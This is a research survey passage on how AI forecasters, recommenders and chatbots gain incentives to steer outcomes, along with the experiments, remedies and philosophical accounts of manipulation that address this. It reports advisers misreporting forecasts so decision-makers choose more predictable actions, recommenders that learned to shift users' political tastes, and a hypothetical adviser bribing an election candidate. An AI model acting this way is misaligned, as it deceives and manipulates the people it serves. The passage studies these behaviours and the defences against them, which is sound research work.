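With more than two outcomes, expected utility leaves out much of what a decision-maker may want to know, such as the chance of a particular disaster. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that always encourages the best recommendation can't also strictly reward honesty about such details. If it did, the adviser would sometimes recommend a worse action because its results were easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues find an exception when the designer knows a minimum difference in expected utility between any two actions. The designer can then add an accuracy score no larger than that difference without changing which action the adviser prefers. However, if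 two actions are almost equally good, the accuracy score has to be very small.

The larger problem is that the adviser is again rewarded for an outcome. If utility means Ana's rating after a year, the assistant gains by recommending the better option, but also by lowering her expectations or altering the survey. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account of the competitive approach described below, makes this objection. If the designers could write down the decision-maker's utility in advance, they would have solved much of the problem of aligning AI with human values. If they rely on a later report instead, the adviser can raise its reward through bribery or threats. The mathematics of shares gives the right recommendation when utility is fixed and correctly measured, but steering can undermine both conditions.

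### Making two advisers compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule but uses at least two advisers. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − [1/(n − 1)] Σ s(pⱼ, q), summing over every j other than i.

Here n is the number of advisers, pᵢ is adviser i's forecast for the action taken, q is the true probability given that action, and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The total across all advisers is always zero, so one adviser can gain only if another loses.

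Suppose two advisers both know Ana's true chances and report them. Each has an expected accuracy score of −0.693 if she accepts and −0.562 if she declines, so the difference between their scores is zero either way. Making the outcome more or less predictable changes both scores equally, so neither adviser gains an advantage over the other.

Hudson also has to rule out a situation in which both advisers lie and neither has a reason to stop. One rule is for Ana to judge each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If both advisers put her chance of satisfaction at 20% if she accepts and 25% if she declines, she declines. But either adviser could change its forecast for accepting to the true 50%. Ana would then accept, and that adviser would expect to outscore its rival by 0.223.

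Exaggerating also fails. Suppose both advisers put her chance at 60% if she declines, so she declines. If one of them switched to the true 25%, she would still decline because the other's 60% still counts, and the adviser who switched would expect to outscore the other by 0.253.

In the general proof, an honest adviser never expects to lose, because no forecast has a better expected score than the truth. The scores add up to zero, so in any equilibrium, where neither adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts, both must expect zero. If the advisers' lies made Ana miss the best action, at least one of them could expect more than zero by correcting a lie, so that can't be an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, therefore, Ana takes the best action and both advisers forecast its result honestly.

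Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this guarantee has to be zero-sum in this way, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident. The guarantee doesn't cover forecasts for actions the decision-maker rejects, although a very inaccurate one gives the rival a chance to gain. Ana can get honest forecasts for more options by choosing at random among those she finds acceptable. Unlike the method of Chen, Kash and colleagues, this never requires her to risk choosing a terrible option.

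### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea in an artificial world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network fixed the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences read the forecasts and usually chose the action that looked best. Hudson trained the forecasting models on a standard accuracy score and gave them full credit for their effect on the decision-maker's choice, which deliberately created an incentive to steer it.

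Models trained on this score alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's utility stopped improving at about the same time as the drop. The models had learned to misreport some actions so that the decision-maker would choose more predictable ones. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and utility kept rising.

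Hudson created the competition in two ways. One compared a model with a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off parts of the same model to produce two slightly different forecasts. In a second experiment, both methods reduced steering in models that had already learned it. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as training without credit for influence. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked better than training without that credit, but its advantage over identical copies was not statistically significant.

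As the formula predicts, using identical copies gave the same result as removing the credit. If two forecasts are the same, their scores differ by zero for every action, so an adviser earns nothing by moving the decision-maker from one action to another. The experiment therefore shows that zero-sum scoring can remove an incentive that ordinary training would reward. It provides much less evidence about advisers with different knowledge or with other ways to affect people. Hudson doubts that larger experiments of this kind would reveal much about AI systems that pursue goals, and puts more weight on the proofs.

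### When the advisers know different things

The proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Suppose Ana averages two advisers' forecasts for each option, and one adviser knows nothing and always answers 50%. That adviser's accuracy score is −0.693 whatever happens, so subtracting it from the informed adviser's score no longer cancels the reward for predictability. If the informed adviser is honest, Ana accepts the job and the informed adviser's expected score is zero. If it instead gives a falsely low forecast of 20% for accepting, the average for that option falls to 35%, below the 37.5% for declining. Ana then declines, and the informed adviser's expected score is 0.131.

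Using copies of one model would give the advisers the same knowledge, but each copy has to treat the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that assumes the other will always match its own forecast expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so the competition gives it no reason to be honest. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* describes getting copies to reason in the required way as an open problem. Hudson also searched for a rule that would work when advisers have private information and now doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that Ana's choice reveals something about the other adviser's report. An adviser therefore has reason to forecast what will happen given that she chose the action, rather than what the action would lead to.

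Two advisers can't both raise their scores by colluding, because their scores always add up to zero. With three or more, some could cooperate against the rest, but Hudson shows that this can help the decision-maker. When she averages many forecasts, one honest adviser may be unable to change her mind, while a group of all but one can correct a lie and share the gain. These results cover only what advisers earn from accuracy. If two advisers have some other reason to want Ana to decline, scores of zero won't deter them from colluding.

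The decision-maker must also be able to describe the available actions in enough detail. Hudson shows that a long list is manageable, because the advisers can compare one half of it with the other and then divide the better half again. A thousand options take about ten comparisons. If another model first predicts which option the search would select, one comparison between that option and all the rest is enough. But the search can't find actions that nobody has described, and if the description leaves out a detail, such as Ana's lease, the forecasts can influence what she does.

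Finally, the advisers must have no way to affect the outcome except through their forecasts. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, one reader imagines an election that everyone expects Bob to win. An adviser could bribe Bob to withdraw, forecast a victory for Alice, and outscore all its rivals. Hudson agrees that the incentive would exist but replies that predictive models can, by default, only make predictions. That defence is weaker for an assistant that also writes to Ana or uses software on her behalf, because it could act to make its own forecast come true and its rival's fail.

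## When learning systems pick up the incentive

The ideal forecasters and advisers in the proofs know in advance how people will react to anything they announce. A real system has to learn this from its rewards, and some kinds of training give it no way to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) therefore distinguishes whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. Training reveals the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to behave that way more often than by chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. An incentive is hidden if it is present but training does not reveal it.

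A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are harder to predict. If it learns from one click at a time, it gets no credit for changing who comes back, so the incentive stays hidden. A procedure that compares whole recommenders over a longer period can reveal the incentive. Even then, a recommender may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive those users away may be too hard. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues identify only which incentives are present, not whether a system will pursue them.

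### Two tests for a short-sighted learner

If a system doesn't steer, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the system may be too weak to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to separate these explanations. The tasks are so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.

In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average penalty of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25. The learner can therefore lower its penalty by misreporting the second number to make the first predictable.

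The second test uses reinforcement learning. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the learner half a point immediately but loses it a full point at the next step. The training is myopic, meaning it credits each move only with its immediate reward, so the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it gives up reward now to improve the learner's later circumstances, which myopic training is supposed to prevent.

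Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the procedure replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed both tests, especially when the intervals were short, even though the scoring formula did not change and each learner's own training stayed as short-sighted as before. A learner that happened to cooperate faced better circumstances later, so it scored higher and was copied.

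Failures occurred even when the procedure selected learners after every step, so a longer horizon can't fully explain them. A correlation between a learner's current and past actions also contributes. In a population of cooperators, all earning 0, a learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5, and the procedure copies it. When it defects a second time in a row, it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators, and selection starts to remove it and its copies.

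A control experiment showed that this correlation can matter without any outer loop. It used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Such a learner tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. In 10 of 30 runs it came to cooperate most of the time, though it was supposed to maximize only the present step's reward. This failure required a contrived start, with one artificial memory of defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the learner always defected.

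Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so a learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although small populations with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

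These tasks are far too simple to show how often real systems steer, but they do establish that changing only the training procedure can change how a system raises its score.

### Recommenders that learn to change tastes

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learns to predict clicks, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increases that user type's interest in the topic, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. Across 20 trials, adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster.

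Some of this change would have happened anyway, because the simulation makes every recommendation influence users. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those with the outer loop caused less change than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Only fairly capable recommenders seem to have exploited the incentive. Context swapping failed here because the copies of the environment drifted apart, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

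*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies an ordinary Q-learning recommender with no outer loop. Like recommenders built for long-term engagement, it gets credit for later clicks. It shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The five simulated users range from strongly left to strongly right. Each time a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises on average, up to a ceiling of 75%.

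A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Showing only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average if the user's tastes didn't change. But suppose seven right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to its maximum. Showing those seven first and left-wing articles afterwards would get about 18 clicks.

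The algorithm learned such a policy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same three phases with users it had not encountered in training. It showed the centrist, whose tastes it could not shift, the kind of articles they already liked.

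Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude policy that recommends at random for ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards, so they find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative policy instead. But ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy polarises people too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a recommender would lose by not changing people's tastes.

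### Estimating and penalising the shift

A company would prefer to discover such a policy before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict how simulated users' tastes would change under a new recommender, using records of what the users had seen and chosen. The network had no direct data on tastes, so it inferred them from choices using an assumed formula that links the two. Its predictions were almost as good as those of a method given an exact description of how tastes changed.

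The method also needs a standard for acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspect. Their two rough standards are the tastes a user started with and the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations. They score each recommendation by how engaging the user would have found it with each set of tastes. They trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the sum of these two scores and ordinary engagement.

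The simulation represents tastes as directions on a circle. Users' choices are more predictable in some directions, so moving people there raises engagement. The results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users were:

| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | Engagement with initial tastes | Engagement with tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
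| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing people's tastes so that they liked what it recommended. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less, so removing the long-term incentive does not prevent tastes from changing.

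The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The penalised recommender scored best on the sum of the three measures, which is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that sum.

A more demanding trial trained the recommenders using only the learned model of users, as a company would have to. Tested on the true simulated users, the penalised recommender still scored 15.5 in total, against 3.4 for the unpenalised one. A company relying on the learned model would have ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.2, more than twice its true value.

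### How much the simulated psychology matters

The three simulations make different assumptions about people. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, seeing an article makes users like its topic more. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, seeing the other side's articles makes partisans like their own side more. Carroll and colleagues adapt a theory from economics in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient given what they expect to be offered. To increase a left-wing partisan's interest in left-wing news, a recommender would show left-wing articles in the first simulation and right-wing articles in the second.

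The simulations are good evidence that standard algorithms can find a profitable way of changing tastes where one exists, but they are weak evidence about which ways exist among real people or whether the effects are large enough for a recommender to detect. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. Krueger and colleagues got their recommender results only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The simulations also don't establish which changes in taste are wrong, which depends on what counts as manipulation.

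### Four routes to steering without direct credit

Forecasters often train in the safer-looking way that treats the event as fixed. The adjustments usually come from gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of a neural network's parameters would alter its score. Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster might come to exploit its influence regardless:

1. The model searches among possible forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score, counting the forecast's effect on the event. Developers might build in such a search, or the model might learn it.
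2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models. Population-based training does this, and so does a market in which the forecasters with the best records win the customers.
3. The model trains only on past events, and then generalises badly when developers release it into a world that it knows it can influence.
4. Developers produce powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients at all.

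The unit tests are direct evidence for the second route, though only on a small scale. The third route matters most for language models, because developers commonly train them on past events and then use them in the present. A model that aims to describe the world accurately and a model that aims for a high score give the same forecasts on past events, so training on those events can't favour either one. The two may behave differently once a forecast can change what happens. It is unknown how likely a model is to learn to aim for a high score.

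### Language models trained on real events

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and later added about 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model read headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score, a measure of forecast error where lower is better. On 1,265 later questions, the median of seven forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 model and 0.151 for the market's own prices. In simulated trading, the forecasts earned $52 on bets costing $433.

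These events were already over, so the model could not influence them, and the simulated bets didn't move any prices. Hudson's third route is still possible, since someone could use the finished model to trade or advise on events that haven't happened yet.

Extreme forecasts alone are weak evidence of steering. A forecaster that was making events more certain might give them, but Turtel and colleagues also found them in a model that had no influence over the events it forecast. When trained with a common algorithm and no safeguards, the model put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers blame a step in the algorithm that rescales the rewards for each question and so weakens the penalty for a confident mistake. Without that step, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%.

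*FutureWorld* trains models on live events. Each evening, it gives the model 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. The model must search the web at least once before answering. The system discards questions whose results aren't available the following evening (about 36% over five days). After eight days, among other gains, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities more closely matched how often events happened.

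A forecast can influence an event here only if someone who can affect the event sees the forecast. The Polymarket questions used by Turtel and colleagues include how many times Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at a press appearance, which he could easily change, whereas nobody who reads a forecast of the weather in Dallas can change the weather. The design of *FutureWorld* does not include showing its forecasts to people who could affect the events.

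Even if people did act on the forecasts, the training algorithm would remove much of the incentive to influence events. The model produces four answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above average. All four are scored against the same outcome, so if one made the event more predictable, similar forecasts among the other three would gain about as much and the relative scores would hardly change. Identical advisers gained nothing from steering in Hudson's competition for the same reason. Turtel and colleagues' best forecaster used a different algorithm, which compares each score with a learned estimate of the expected score. If the questions were live and the forecasts had an audience, that algorithm would reward influence, even though the scoring rule would be the same.

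Developers can also change what the score depends on. *FutureWorld* describes Echo, a system from the company UniPat AI, which works on live questions but rewards the forecasting process against a rubric, so changing the event would not raise its reward. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used market prices as the target. A single outcome is a noisy training signal. If a die lands on six, for example, a forecast of 100% scores higher than the correct forecast of one in six. Levy took 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions that were still open, gave small models a summary of relevant information, and rewarded them for matching the current price. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market price than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, which shows that it learned to imitate the market but not that it predicts events better.

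Training a model to predict a market price instead of the event itself removes the reward for changing the event, but can create one for changing the price. Levy's models could not influence the price they were scored against, because it was the price at the time of the question. If a developer recorded the price after publishing the forecast, the model could gain by persuading traders to agree with it. That would often be easier than changing the event, and the reward would arrive sooner.

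No one appears to have published a test of whether a language model trained on outcomes has learned to steer the events it forecasts. The experiments here measured accuracy, calibration, trading profit or agreement with the market. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists ways of handling feedback between published forecasts and their outcomes as future work. A direct test could train two copies of a model on the same live questions and show only one copy's forecasts to people able to affect the events. It could then check whether that copy's forecasts became less honest in the direction that made events easier to predict.

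## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

Tests of whether forecasts became less honest have a clear standard, which is reporting the true probability, but there is no such standard when a system's job is to change someone. Suppose Rosa, a smoker, asks an AI coach to help her quit, and the company rewards the coach if she is still not smoking six months later. The coach can succeed only by influencing her, so an experimenter who counted every change in Rosa as a bad result would fail every coach that worked. In their 2023 work on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues make this point about software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn. Such software has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without one.

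Two other cases are harder to judge. In the first, a man is about to book a flight, and a travel assistant that earns commission on train tickets tells him about several recent plane crashes, all of them real. In the second, a video service rewarded for viewing time moves a viewer from documentaries to celebrity quarrels over a year. It never tells her anything false, and she enjoys what she watches.

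Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation that would decide such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Writers on AI have mostly used the idea of bypassing reason, often focusing on influence that the person doesn't notice.

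### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as influence that the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. By this definition, Rosa's coach is not manipulating her, since she asked for its help and knows what it is trying to do. The video service probably is manipulating its viewers, because few of them would notice a change spread over a year. The travel assistant is harder to classify. The traveller can see that he is reading about plane crashes, but he doesn't know that the assistant earns money if he takes the train. Some philosophers would still call this manipulation because the purpose is hidden.

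The main objection to the hidden-influence view is that some manipulation is obvious. Suppose the coach messages Rosa twenty times a day to say that she is letting her children down. She knows what it is doing, yet most people would call a guilt trip manipulative. Defenders of the view can reply that a person who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, so the messages must be wrong for some other reason. Even if this reply is right, it doesn't help a developer decide whether the coach may behave this way.

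Hidden influence is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert, but they leave open whether the person must be unaware of the system's existence, its training or the way it makes choices. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender makes its choices, so almost every recommender would count as covert if that understanding were required. Asking people whether a system changed them is also unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

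### Bypassing reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow if it covers only influences that work without any deliberation, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. Guilt trips and exaggeration would not count as manipulation. The definition is too broad if it covers every influence other than evidence and argument, since it would then include dressing well for an interview, or a coach showing Rosa a photograph of a smoker's lung. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that graphic warnings about smoking are manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new.

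*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition between these extremes. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that damage the person's decision-making.

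They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and also shame a client about her body, so an evaluator would have to judge each message from Rosa's coach separately. The travel assistant's facts are true, but it has picked only the frightening ones. El-Sayed and colleagues list both cherry-picking and fearmongering among the features that contribute to harmful persuasion.

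The philosopher Robert Noggle's trickery account gives a good explanation of why crash reports are worse than the photograph of a lung, even though both use fear. He describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. An emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Smoking is very dangerous, but a list of crashes makes flying seem far more dangerous than it is. The drawback is that somebody has to decide how much fear is appropriate, and philosophers disagree about whether to use the influencer's own standard or an objective one. For an AI system, the objective standard seems more workable because it is unclear what the system's own standard would be.

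In experiments, an evaluator can apply a test based on process to a transcript without waiting to see what happens to the user. The test is less useful for the video service, which gives the viewer no arguments to examine. El-Sayed and colleagues restrict their analysis to systems that generate text, and include recommenders only when companies use them together with such systems.

### Harm

Checking whether influence did harm may not be enough to identify manipulation. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Suppose Rosa's coach falsely tells her that a scan has found a shadow on her lung, and she quits smoking that day. She is healthier than she would have been, so the lie passes a test based on her health alone. Many philosophers would still say the coach wronged her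 by interfering with her ability to decide for herself, even if the benefit was worth it.

Honest persuasion can also lead to harm. An AI system may persuade someone to eat more healthily by giving good reasons, and the person may go on to develop an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion, which only manipulation causes, and harm from the outcome, which honest persuasion can cause too.

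Under an outcome reward, an honest coach and a lying coach earn the same reward if Rosa stops smoking, and the lying coach earns more if lies work better. An experiment that recorded only whether users ended up better off could therefore miss manipulation that the reward encouraged.

### What intent can mean for a trained model

People who manipulate others usually do so intentionally. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum include intention in their definition of manipulation, while the philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator pursue some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Both requirements are hard to apply to a trained model, which may have nothing like a human intention.

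Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if outsiders can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish a harmful message that a model produced by chance, perhaps while trying out actions in training, from a pattern of messages that reliably serves its objective. They stress that designers are responsible in either case.

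Ashton offers one way to make this more precise, borrowed from criminal law. A system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The travel assistant could have said something else, can see which tickets people buy, and earns commission. Foresight is harder to establish, because investigators can't directly read what a language model predicts will happen.

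Testing behaviour partly avoids that problem. Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could train a second copy of the travel assistant with simulated travellers who ignore news of crashes, and check whether it still mentions crashes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender comes close to passing such a test, because it treated the centrist, whose tastes it could not shift, differently from the partisans. But it was a simple learning algorithm with no explicit plan, so it probably did not foresee anything. A company deciding whether to release a system probably doesn't need to know whether the system foresees its effects, because a reliable pattern of behaviour is reason enough to intervene.

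Carroll and colleagues place different notions of manipulation on four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not combine these into a single definition. An incentive to manipulate is not sufficient, because a system may fail to act on it, and it is not necessary, because a language model can copy manipulation from novels and websites without being rewarded for it. A definition that left out intent would count accidents as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. Deciding which changes are harmful requires value judgements.

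### If the system can change what a person wants

These value judgements are especially difficult for the video service. By December the viewer really does prefer celebrity quarrels and thinks the service has improved, but in January she would have been dismayed to learn that her tastes would change this way. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which version of a person's preferences developers should use to judge a system that can change those preferences.

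In ordinary reinforcement learning, a task consists of the possible states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind (their preferences, beliefs and emotions). The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so two versions of a person can give the same event different scores. They call a task normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every version the person could become, in which case somebody has to choose which versions' scores count.

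In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which lets him keep or return to his natural views. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 when he holds his natural views and at +100 once he is converted. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the system acts three times. If each action is scored by Bob's values at the time, showing him the theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy is to convert him. The total is 300 if his final values are used for all three actions. If his initial values are used, the total is −300, and the system does best by leaving him alone.

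Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. The table gives the best policy for a Bob who starts with his natural views:

| Whose values count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His values at each moment | Convert him | Rewards changing him if the gain lasts long enough |
| His final values | Convert him | Ignores what he wanted before |
| His initial values | Leave him alone | Can lock in whatever he starts with |
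| The values he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving them |
| His values at each moment, provided they evolve as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Forbids nearly everything |
| His current values, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Permits influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| One set of values the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | The designer must know which values are right |
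| Those of every version he could become, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders that learn from clicks over time come closest to scoring each moment by the values the person holds at that moment. Carroll and colleagues study this objective for a simplified person who has two possible sets of values and can't change back. They prove that influencing the person scores highest over a long enough period if the changed person would give a higher average score than the unchanged person could.

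Fixing the values in advance doesn't always remove the incentive to change them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will keep him one, and convert him again if he recovers. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry, which changes what he wants, and keeps him there even though he now scores every step at −10.

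Judging an AI by the values people would have had without its influence avoids locking Bob in, because he would recover if left alone. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on longing to be a poet. Developers could instead forbid any policy that changes how a person's values evolve, but in most of the examples that leaves only inaction. This rule would exclude Rosa's coach as soon as the coach made her want cigarettes less.

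Carroll and colleagues themselves propose the veto, which requires every version of the person to rate the system at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, developers choose one that they can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This allows some beneficial influence, but even versions of the person that never come about have a veto. If Rosa could become someone who loved smoking and resented all help, that possible Rosa could block the coach. If only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all.

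The mathematics can't determine which objective is right. Suppose the system gets Bob to go running instead, which he hates at first and then comes to love. The numbers could be identical, yet many people would now want the system to go ahead. The examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

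### Baselines for acceptable change

A developer could compare the change in a person with the change that would have happened anyway, as the "safe shifts" penalty for recommenders tries to do. But it is unclear what "anyway" means. Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask whether the alternative to a recommender is random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues replied in 2024 that comparison with an inactive system is still useful for analysing influence, and that developers should be more cautious where they can't define the comparison well. That seems right, but the comparison helps developers detect influence, not judge whether it is legitimate. Rosa would have gone on smoking without the coach, so the comparison shows that the coach influenced her, but not that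 the influence was wrong.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes looking at people's preferences about their own preferences. Rosa craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't, so a coach that reduces the craving gives her a change she wants. People also care about how they change. Someone may be glad to acquire a taste by exploring but object to acquiring the same taste because a company planned it.

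Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could change these higher wishes as well, but reply that such wishes are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But the wish might be less stable if a system were rewarded for changing it. Asking users early is a better safeguard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The early answer is more reliable, since the converted Bob would approve of his conversion. Even then, a platform that profits from viewing time has a reason to ignore the answer.

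Consent seems to explain why Rosa's coach is acceptable. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone could ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so consent can show that an influence is legitimate only if the consent itself was free of manipulation. A person's earlier and later consent may also conflict. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some.

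A partial reply is to make consent specific and renew it. Rosa can agree to daily reminders, rule out lies, and decide in advance what the coach should do if she asks it to stop. A recommender can show users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. This approach works better for Rosa than for the viewer, because no single video changes the viewer enough to be worth asking for consent.

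### Where EU law draws the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft, whose wording differs from the law in force. The draft banned subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if they had the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The technique also had to lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

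The draft required all these conditions to be met at once, so it set a much higher bar than any of the philosophical tests. The coach that lied about the scan would probably have escaped the ban because Rosa benefited, and so would the travel assistant, because a slower journey is hardly significant harm. The video service would have been hard to prosecute, because the case would have depended on finding a purposeful technique and a harmful decision in a year of small recommendations.

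## Language models trained on users' approval

The simulated recommenders could influence people only by choosing what to show them. A chatbot writes its own messages, so it has many more ways to win a user's approval. Developers have reasons to train on that approval anyway. Users give a thumbs up for free, whereas developers have to pay annotators. Users' ratings can also teach a model to suit different people, and satisfied users tend to come back.

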